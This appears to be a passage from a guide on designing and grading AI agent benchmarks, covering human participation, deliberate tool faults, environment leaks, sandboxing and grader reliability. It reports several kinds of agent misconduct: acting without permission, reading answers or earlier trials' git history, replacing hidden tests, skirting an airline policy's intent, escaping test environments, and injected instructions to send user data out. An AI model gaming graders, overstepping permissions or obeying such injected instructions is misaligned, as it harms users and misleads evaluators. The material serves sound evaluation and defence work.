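In many jobs the other person not only answers questions but may also check a draft, approve a payment or take over. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, partly models this by letting the customer act on the shared environment as well as talk. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts tasks from τ²-bench and another benchmark so that the amount of human participation can vary. Its 397 tasks cover retail, telephone support, airlines, programming, research and bargaining.

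The scale has five levels. At A1 the agent works alone, and at A2 it asks a person for input only at key points. At A3 the agent and the person work as equal partners. At A4 the person leads and the agent assists, and at A5 the work depends on the person throughout. Wu and colleagues tested A1, A3 and A4.

In one airline task, a customer wants the cheapest economy flights for the day after her current booking, but the agent doesn't know at first which cabin she wants. Working alone, it kept her in business class and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, proposed the flights, got her approval and passed.

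Across five models and six domains, moving from A1 to A3 raised the success rate by 8.4 points on average. But in the customer-service tasks, the person has information that the agent needs, so an agent working alone is bound to fail many of them. Programming and research give a fairer comparison, because there the agent has the full assignment from the start. In those two domains, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all three levels:

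| | A1: agent alone | A3: equal partners | A4: person leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

At A4 the person did less than the name suggests, supplying a fixed set of useful information once, at a set point in the conversation. With this help, 27 tasks that had failed at A3 passed, but 13 that had passed at A3 failed. Wu and colleagues attribute these 13 failures to help that came too early or was redundant or distracting.

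The person's rights and character also affect the results. In tasks where an action needed permission, a person who could only clarify or give feedback prevented unauthorised actions in about half of the tasks, while a person who could approve or block the action prevented them in all. With the same task and rights, changing the person's character moved the success rate by up to 63 points in bargaining and 33 in research, but by less than 7 in the customer-service domains.

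All of these people are simulated, by default with GPT-4.1, which also judges the results and is one of the agents tested. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, gained the most from participation, which may be partly because a model works well with a copy of itself. The gains with real colleagues would also be smaller if simulated colleagues are as cooperative as simulated customers. The study is therefore better evidence that the level of participation changes the score than of the size of that change. The Remote Labor Index's standard prompt forbids questions, so a high score on it doesn't show how well an agent works with a client who can answer them.

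### Tools that fail on purpose

Most test environments are also too easy because their tools always work. In a real deployment, a service may time out, return last week's figures, or return text that an attacker wrote. It is better to cause these problems deliberately in testing, because a developer can't repeat ones that happen by chance.

AgentCheck does this with the recordings described above. The first run uses the real tools. In the second, AgentCheck gives the agent the same replies but changes one. If the agent then behaves differently, the changed reply is the likely cause. The developer can add a remedy, such as an instruction to retry, and run the agent a third time with the same fault. AgentCheck works with any tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

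Mazumder and Lia supply 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Four of the faults are open failures, such as a timeout or a refused permission. In another four, the tool returns bad data without any warning: it is out of date, contradictory, about the wrong subject or empty. The last four are attacks, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's data to an outside address. To pass, the agent has to respond sensibly, for example by reporting the error instead of making up a value. Five agents had these results:

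| | Open failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini, simple harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini, reason-and-act harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on the scenarios with bad data. In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three agents presented this figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

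The remedies showed the same divide. For Llama, retrying raised success on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Nothing Mazumder and Lia tried helped much with out-of-date data, where success stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10. This makes sense, since a second call to the same tool will return the same old figure.

A test like this is only useful if it gives the same result when repeated. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of the scenarios with the same saved replies, and every pass or fail result was the same. They conclude that any difference between two runs comes from the fault and not from noise, which is slightly too strong. With no changes in 36 scenarios, the true share that would change could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. The saved replies also remove the variation that live tools would bring.

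Code decides whether each trial passes. A model grader adds labels for whether the agent detected the fault, how it tried to recover and whether it told the user about its uncertainty. Two people labelled the same 224 examples, and the kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were:

| | Model and first person | Model and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
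| Recovering | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The model grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and much better than TraceDance's panel of model graders did. These figures support the labels but not the code that decides passes and fails, and the two don't always match. The model grader judged that the agents had passed the fault on in 52% of runs, while the code failed only about 23%. Mazumder and Lia treat the model's figure as an upper limit because the model may apply that label too readily.

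The totals don't show how reliable an agent will be in use, because each fault has ten scenarios no matter how often it occurs in practice, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves.

### When the environment breaks by accident

Some environments break by accident, which may raise or lower the score. One common cause is something left over from an earlier trial. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, doesn't restore its database between runs or protect it from changes, so one agent could alter the data the next one searches. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking at work from previous trials in the git history, a code project's record of changes.

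Leftover data is especially harmful when it includes the answer. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The evaluation harness ran the correct program first and left its results in the processor's memory, so an agent's program could read them without calculating anything. Zhu and colleagues describe this both as leftover data and as a failure to isolate the answers. Clearing the memory or running the two programs separately would fix it.

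SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could have scored 100% without doing any of the work.

Resource limits usually lower the score. Some agents failed WebArena tasks because its sites limited the number of requests, which had nothing to do with the agents' ability. A shortage of memory can make many trials fail together, and Anthropic points out that such trials are not independent. Twenty failures caused by one machine running out of memory are evidence of a single problem with the machine and don't measure the agent's ability. It helps to record environment errors separately from failed trials and to rerun the affected trials.

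Zhu and colleagues collected ten checks on the setup of tasks and environments in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied them to ten well-known benchmarks. In plain words, the checks are:

| Check | What the designer should do | Benchmarks that failed it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| T.1 | State the version of every tool | 3 |
| T.2 | Keep outside services available, and allow for their rate limits | 2 |
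| T.3 | Notice when a service fails, and stop or handle the error | 2 |
| T.4 | Clear everything left over from earlier trials | 1 |
| T.5 | Keep the answers completely out of the agent's reach | 2 |
| T.6 | Make sure the setup doesn't change over time | 1 |
| T.7 | Verify that the expected answers are correct | 2 |
| T.8 | Verify that each task can be solved | 2 |
| T.9 | Include a program that solves every task automatically | 4 |
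| T.10 | Remove any flaw that lets an agent pass without doing the task | 2 |

The wording of T.10 follows UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. The paper instead explains T.10 as a way to find such flaws by looking closely at odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut this way in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often because the server was on their network, so they could contact it directly. After the designers blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

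Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one check. τ-bench passed all ten checks because the checklist counts its weakness against agents that do nothing under grading. The ten checks also don't cover simulated people. A designer whose environment includes a simulated customer needs an eleventh check, comparing some trials with trials that involve real people.

### Keeping the agent inside

An agent that can act on a test environment may also be able to act outside it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models breach three real organisations. Whatever else went wrong, the models must have had a route from the tests to the outside world. CVE-Bench's network problem was similar but harmless, because the server that the agents reached belonged to the test.

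The safest test environment blocks every outside connection that the designer has not allowed. The agent gets copies of the websites and software it needs, invented customers, and passwords that work only inside the test. Before the first trial, the designer also has to test the boundary, for instance by trying to reach their own outside server from inside the environment. Telling the agent to stay inside is not enough, because the evaluation also tests whether it follows instructions.

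Developers who connect their own tools should use test accounts and made-up data, especially when a test includes deliberate faults. One of AgentCheck's attacks tells the agent to send a user's data to an outside address, and an agent that fails the test will try to do so. If the tools are live and the data is real, the attempt could leak that data.

Isolating a test environment makes it less realistic, and how much less depends on the agent's job. The loss of realism is small for an agent that edits files or handles refunds in a company's own database, since a copy can contain nearly everything the agent would use. It is much greater for an agent that does research on the web, installs software or deals with other companies, because a sealed environment removes the things that make the work difficult. The designer can recover some of the difficulty with recorded pages and a local store of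 software packages, or by letting the agent read chosen live sites but not send anything to them. Even reading needs care, since a web request can also carry data out. A sealed world of invented companies may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is in a test, and the model may then behave differently than it would at work.

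## Grading outcomes with code

When a trial ends, the evaluation harness has the agent's output, such as an answer, a program or a changed database. A code check compares this output with something the designer prepared beforehand. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, but each kind of check has its own typical errors.

### Matching text

The simplest check looks for an expected piece of text. If it compares the whole answer, it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. For example, a grader set to match "63 minutes" will fail an agent that writes "1 hour 3 minutes". Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. The designer can either accept equivalent answers or state the required format in the task, in which case an agent that ignores the format has made a real mistake.

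Many graders instead look for the expected text anywhere in the answer. This allows extra words, but it also passes "The refund is not $54.04" and an agent that lists every price in the shop. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the expected text comes straight from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. That agent also passes the deliberately impossible tasks because it leaves the database unchanged, which brings its total score to 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

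### Running tests on a program

Agents that write software are usually graded with unit tests, which run one part of a program and check the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 public Python projects. Each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. The second passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass both sets without seeing them.

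A false pass happens when the tests omit an important case. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a charting library, where a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values mishandled missing data. The test deletes both x and y from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing x values and missing y values separately, then raised an error if the remaining lists differed in length. This patch passed the test but fails when a single row lacks only its x value.

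Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues summarise found tests this weak in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. These tests raised agents' scores by only about 2%, but that made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A project's maintainers may also reject a patch that passes thorough tests.

End-to-end tests run the whole program as a user would. They can also miss cases, and they may give different results on repeated runs, for instance when a page loads slowly.

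### Random inputs and a reference program

If a correct program already exists, the grader can run it and the agent's program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Programmers call this fuzz testing. It covers far more inputs than a person would write by hand, but it catches a wrong program only if that program gives a different result on at least some of them.

A program could pass some tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, without doing the calculation. One type of task was to calculate relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. If every random x lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so a program that just returns 0 will pass. Another was to calculate the mean of softmax(x). Softmax turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. KernelBench varied the values in its inputs but not their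 shape, so n stayed the same and a program could pass by returning the same number every time.

It also kept the data's memory layout fixed. It passed one program that would read leftover values from memory whenever the processor ran more parallel threads than there were numbers to add up.

To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to find flaws in a sample of generated programs and write a test for each flaw. People then verified the tests. When the team ran them on all the programs from one earlier system, they found that the share counted as correct had been 31 percentage points too high. Another agent's programs might contain more or fewer such flaws.

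### Comparing final states

For an agent that changes a database or a set of files, the grader can compare the final state with the one that a successful trial should produce:

pass if, and only if, the final state is in A

Here A is the set of acceptable final states. If A leaves out an acceptable state, the check wrongly fails an agent that reaches it. When the customer may choose between a credit card and a gift card, A must include a state for each. BIRD, the benchmark of database queries, has a similar problem with ties. One of its questions asks for the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a query could reasonably return all of them or just one, but BIRD accepts only the result of its own query.

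A check gives false passes if it covers too little of the environment. Suppose an agent returns a customer's water bottle as asked but also cancels another customer's order. A check that reads only the status of the first customer's order will pass the agent. τ-bench would catch the mistake because it compares the whole database, but WebArena and OSWorld might miss it.

Databases often record the time of each change, so a check that compares everything will fail every trial unless the designer decides which fields may vary. The number of acceptable states also grows quickly, since two refund methods and three equally cheap chairs give six. When there are more than a handful, it is easier to write conditions than to list every state. For example, the code can check that the refund goes to one of the customer's own payment methods and that no other order has changed.

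The state the grader checks for must also be one that only a successful agent would produce. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, includes an attack in which the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query. If the application then responds slowly, the attacker knows that the database ran the command, and can use such delays to work out what the database contains. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log. But an agent could get the word into the log without the database executing the command, so the grader passed failed attacks.

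Code can also check the transcript, as with the identity check in Anthropic's refund example, but Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls. A rule that only requires one step to come before another lets the agent choose its other steps.

### How large the false passes were

Zhu and colleagues measured several of these faults in their audit of July 2025. All of the errors in this table are false passes:

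| Benchmark | Fault | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Leaving the database unchanged passes the impossible tasks | 38 points, for an agent that returns empty replies |
| KernelBench | The random inputs miss edge cases, shapes and memory layouts | 31 points, for one system's programs |
| WebArena | Irrelevant extra text passes, and a model grader accepts empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% |
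| CVE-Bench | A word in a log counts as a successful attack | 32.5 points, or 33 in the paper's summary |

Seven of the ten benchmarks in the audit failed at least one check on grading. The ten were not a random sample. Zhu and colleagues started with a list of 17 benchmarks that had won awards or that leading AI companies had used in 2024 and early 2025, then chose open-source ones that were popular and covered a range of abilities. To show that their checklist could improve a benchmark, they used CVE-Bench, which was not one of the ten and which Zhu and some of the same colleagues had built.

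The figures also can't be subtracted from an agent's score. An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on τ-bench when it should score 0%, but an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the policy and refuses the change has earned its pass on the same task. The 38% is the most that an agent could gain from this fault.

BIRD shows why the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In a checked sample of its tasks, 11.65% of the expected queries were wrong. As an example of how to report this, Zhu and colleagues adjust an agent's measured success rate p₀ with the formula

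μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

where e is the share of wrong queries and μ is the corrected rate. For the leading agent at the time, which scored 74.9%, μ is 69.1%. The formula assumes that every verdict, pass or fail, has the same chance of being wrong. That seems unlikely here. A wrong expected answer will usually reject a correct query, but it will accept an incorrect one only if the agent made a matching mistake. If the agent failed every task that had a wrong answer, and would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, its true success rate was 74.9 / 88.35, or about 85%. The same 11.65% can therefore mean that the score was too high or too low.

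### Good work that failed

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the hardest version and then 95%. Something other than bad grading caused most of this jump, though people sometimes cite it as an example of bad grading.

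In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, the benchmark's developers report that replacing their own agent harness with Claude Code, which constrains the model less, raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, with the grading unchanged. Corrections to grading and tasks then added 17 points, bringing the score to 95%.

Some of the false fails came from a sensible precaution. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95 times in 100. For three runs, the usual formula is

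mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the results. If the code gives exactly the same result each time, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single number. Any difference in rounding then counts as an error. Anthropic mentions an answer of "96.12" that failed because the grader expected "96.124991…". A minimum width for the interval would have prevented this. Other tasks had vague questions with more than one valid reading. The developers checked the model's answers by hand and changed the verdict on eight tasks. They removed a ninth task because it needed data from a web address that no longer worked.

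These corrections came from examining failed trials, a method that can only raise a score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined successful trials as well. They searched the transcripts with a language model and read many of them by hand. They found 15 errors in tasks or grading, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, where the agent could read the answer from results saved in the project's files. Their corrected version keeps 29 of the 45 original tasks and adds 10 new ones. On this version, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.4% to 95.9%. The task sets differ too much for a precise comparison with the earlier 95%, but the earlier score evidently included some passes that the agent could have got without reproducing anything. Other agents have since reached 97% and 100% on the corrected version.

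A simpler mistake affected some tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used to measure the length of tasks agents can complete. Anthropic reports that the instructions asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so an agent that only reached that score would fail.

Opus 4.5's flight booking is a less clear case of a false fail. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader expected the agent to refuse. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes two ways around the rule. The agent could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a cabin that allowed changes and then change the flight. The customer was better off, and each step followed the wording of the policy. But Anthropic acknowledges that the policy existed to prevent this outcome, so an airline might well also count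 the booking as a failure. When Anthropic stated in the policy that no workarounds were allowed, the model stopped looking for them.

Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks and sent the changes to the benchmark's developers. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8%, up from 70.1%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%, up from 70.0%. The two models had scored almost the same on the original tasks because the faults mainly lowered the better model's score. Since Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, an outside check of the changes would make these figures more convincing.

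### Two audits of programming benchmarks

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks that grade agents with unit tests. In February 2026 it published its audit of SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026 it followed with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as a replacement, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The headline figures, 59.4% and about 30%, look as if the newer benchmark were twice as good, but they are shares of different things:

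| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
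| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% and 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those that a strong model had trouble with, where faults are most likely. If all the other tasks were sound, the faulty ones would make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The real share could be higher, particularly if it includes false passes, because tests that accept bad work would rarely show up among tasks that a model fails. The figures for SWE-bench Pro also depend on how many faulty tasks the filter missed, because the 445 tasks it didn't flag are counted as sound.

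The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified, found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was tests that pass only if the solution is written in one particular way. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else fails before any test runs.

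In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task from the mathematics library sympy was based on a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

SWE-bench Pro had both of these problems, along with misleading descriptions and tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers chose these weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents that reviewed it chose them in 4.1%. A missing test seems harder to catch with automated review than an unfair one.

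The audit also makes high scores on SWE-bench Pro hard to interpret. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public part. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task gets 70%, so these models must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of those passes. Memory may explain others, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was missing from the task description. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

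OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Reviewing tasks carefully at the outset doesn't guarantee sound tests. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept only 500, but some of those 500 were still faulty.

### Testing the grader

A designer can find many of these errors by running the grader on work whose correct verdict is already known, starting with the reference solution. If the reference solution fails, either the task or the grader is wrong. A pass shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. Testing a second solution, written independently, gives a better idea of whether the grader accepts others.

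An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and so should one that prints everything it can find. Both are easy to write, but of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, only GAIA reported a score for anything resembling such an agent. When the right action is to refuse, the grader should check for evidence of a refusal as well as an unchanged database.

Unit tests should themselves be tested. One common measure is coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. High coverage isn't enough, because a test can run a line without checking its result. The designer should also write a few plausible wrong solutions and confirm that each one fails. In the seaborn task, a patch that handled only rows with both values missing would have exposed the gap. Language models can write many such solutions and tests with little effort, if a person checks them, as Zhu and colleagues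 did for KernelBench.

The remaining errors tend to appear only after capable agents have tried the tasks. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to reach the faulty grading. Anthropic treats a task that a leading model fails in all of 100 trials as probably broken. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%. A hundred failures therefore make it unlikely that the success rate is above 3%, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out whether the task is hard or impossible. They should also read some successful trials, because a false pass won't show up as a string of failures.

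### Repairing one small check

Suppose a designer writes a task in which a customer wants to return a water bottle from a delivered order and asks how much she will get back. The refund may go to her credit card or her gift card. In the first draft, the grader passes a trial if the order's status is "return requested" and the agent's messages contain "54.04". The designer tries it on five prepared trials:

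| Prepared trial | Correct verdict | First draft | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle to the credit card and says "$54.04" | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the bottle to the gift card and says "54 dollars and 4 cents" | pass | fail | pass |
| Does nothing | fail | fail | fail |
| Returns the bottle and a pet bed, and says "$54.04 for the bottle" | fail | pass | fail |
| Returns the bottle and lists every price in the shop | fail | pass | fail |

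The repaired check compares the whole database with two acceptable states, one for each card, and ignores the time of the change. It also converts every amount of money in the agent's messages to a number and requires 54.04 to be the only amount. That rule could still fail an agent that helpfully mentions the price of a replacement bottle, so the designer will have to check failed trials for this.

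The designer then runs a real agent 20 times, and it never passes. By the formula above, this would be unlikely for an agent with a success rate of more than 14%. In every transcript, the agent asks for the customer's postcode, which it needs to find her account, and she replies that she doesn't know it. The designer had left the postcode out of the customer's instruction. The reference solution passed anyway because the designer had copied the postcode into it from the database. The designer adds the postcode to the instruction and asks somebody who can see only what the agent sees to write the next reference solution.

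## Grading by people, and what it finds that tests miss

Before a designer can test a code check on prepared trials, a person has to decide which trials should pass. This takes a minute for a returned water bottle, but much longer for a video advertisement or a change to a large program, where two competent people may also disagree. Human grading therefore needs its own design, including a measure of how consistent the graders are.

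### Choosing and briefing the graders

The best-qualified grader is usually someone who would have to accept or refuse the work in real life. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared software test results with reviews by METR's own staff, who could see that code lacked documentation but didn't set the standards of the projects it was meant for. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared software project.

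Instructions can also reduce the effect of personal taste. In the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, trained workers and subject experts are told to judge as a reasonable client would.

A grader who knows that a machine did the work may judge it more harshly, or be more easily impressed. In the March study, METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches (proposed code changes), but not which ones. The maintainers may still have been able to guess, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style. They might also have remembered a human patch, since those were already part of the projects.

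The order in which graders see solutions can also affect their verdicts. A maintainer who sees five solutions to the same bug may judge the fifth by comparing it with the other four. METR spread the solutions over several rounds, with each bug appearing at most once per round, and found no sign that verdicts grew harsher or more lenient.

Next, the designer has to decide what to ask the graders. An absolute verdict, such as whether a client would accept the work, produces a success rate, but it can barely separate agents that nearly always fail. In the first Remote Labor Index results, the best and worst agents scored 2.5% and 0.8%, or six projects and two. In a pairwise comparison, graders choose the better of two products. GDPval's experts compared agents' work with that of professionals, while Mazeika and colleagues also had reviewers compare agents with each other. The reviewers picked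 the product that was closer to completing the project, or the better one if both had completed it.

Mazeika and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one agent's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that its product wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With the human freelancers' rating fixed at 1,000, Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between the two. Ratings like these can show progress long before the success rate rises, but an agent can win most of its comparisons without producing work a client would accept.

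More graders help if they make different mistakes. If each of three graders independently gives the wrong verdict with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

If three people independently grade an agent's work as pass or fail, and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority grade is wrong 2.8% of the time. The benefit is much smaller if the graders tend to make the same mistake, for example because none of them opens a file that would have revealed a fault.

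Three graders always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question. On a three-way question they can give three different answers, which the Remote Labor Index records as indifference between the two agents. A designer could instead let the graders discuss the case or ask a more senior person to decide. Discussion helps when one grader has noticed something the others missed, but it also lets a confident grader sway the others. The designer should therefore record each verdict before the discussion starts and calculate agreement from those verdicts.

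### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of trials on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the graders hardly ever agree on which trials succeeded. Suppose two people grade 100 refund trials by a weak agent and 100 by a stronger one:

| | Weak agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the trial | 1 | 45 |
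| Only the first grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail it | 89 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Each grader passes 6 of the weak agent's 100 trials. If they picked those six at random, they would both pass a trial 0.06 × 0.06 of the time and both fail it 0.94 × 0.94 of the time, which adds up to 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders used:

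κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the weak agent, κ is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. Both graders would report a 6% success rate, but they agree on only one success.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common successes are as well as on how careful the graders are. Suppose two graders each give the wrong verdict on 5% of trials, independently of each other. They will agree 90.5% of the time whatever the agent's success rate, but their kappa will be 0.81 if the agent really succeeds in half of its trials and 0.33 if it succeeds in 3%. A low kappa on a very hard benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the grading was careless. It does show that the few recorded successes are uncertain, so evaluators should publish the count for each of the four combinations of the two graders' verdicts,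 not just a single figure for agreement.

### How the Remote Labor Index grades a project

A reviewer reads the client's brief, looks at the input files and the freelancer's product, then examines the agent's product until confident of a verdict. The verdict is a number from 1 to 3:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's product meets the brief less well than the freelancer's or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it |
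| 2 | It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | It meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's |

The reviewer also gives reasons in writing. Three people review each product independently, and the project counts as completed if the majority verdict is 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every product marked as a success, to reduce false passes. Because the audit covered only successes, it could only lower the score, just as rechecking CORE-Bench's failed trials could only raise it.

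Reviewers had up to 20 minutes per verdict and took 11.4 on average. At that rate, grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours of work. Even so, 11.4 minutes is a short time to judge work that took a freelancer 28.9 hours on average. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviewers to agree less often as agents' products become more complex, and suggest using more experienced reviewers and giving them more time.

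Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed a project. On the three-way comparisons between agents, they agreed only 56.9% of the time but chose opposite winners in just 5.9% of cases. Agents almost always failed the completion test, so high agreement on it could arise by chance. Two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of the products would agree 95.1% of the time.

Individually, the reviewers must have passed more than 2.5% of the products. With 94.4% agreement, at least 5.6% of the products got a split vote, but no agent got a majority pass on more than 2.5%, so at least 3% of the products satisfied exactly one of the three reviewers. If one satisfied reviewer had been enough, the average score would have more than doubled. Assuming that 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of reviewers on these agents, the published scores imply a kappa (agreement corrected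 for chance) of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. For the comparisons between agents, where Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, the same formula gives about 0.35. Reviewers may therefore be about as consistent when they pass or fail a product as when they compare two agents.

Even if every split vote had counted as a success, the agents of 2025 would have failed about nine projects in ten. But the split votes make the differences between the agents' scores, such as 2.5% and 1.7%, very weak evidence that one agent was better than another.

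### An overall judgement or a rubric

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but these often failed to capture whether the project was complete. A product could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Judging a product as a whole also saves time, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault doesn't have to work through the rest of a list.

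The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, describes a client who wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic images. The ring made by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded shape. A rubric would have caught this only if its author had thought of the prongs beforehand.

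There is still a good case for rubrics. A reviewer who reads a warm, well-written refund conversation may not notice that the agent never asked for the customer's consent. A rubric that lists consent makes every reviewer check for it. Rubrics also show developers what to fix and can capture partial progress when nearly every trial fails.

But an agent that meets two-thirds of the rubric items on every task may still not complete any task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used rubrics to score models on work that the research organisation Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models, including two newer ones, all fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of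 an employee.

Evaluators can combine the two methods by letting an overall verdict decide whether the trial passes and using categories to explain why. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar by sorting the reviewers' written reasons into categories afterwards. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' products, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A program could have caught many of the unusable files and some of the missing parts, but it would have had much more trouble detecting poor quality, the most common problem.

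### The Remote Labor Index in 2026

By July 2026, the best score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have dropped to 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% would match 38 successes in 240 projects.

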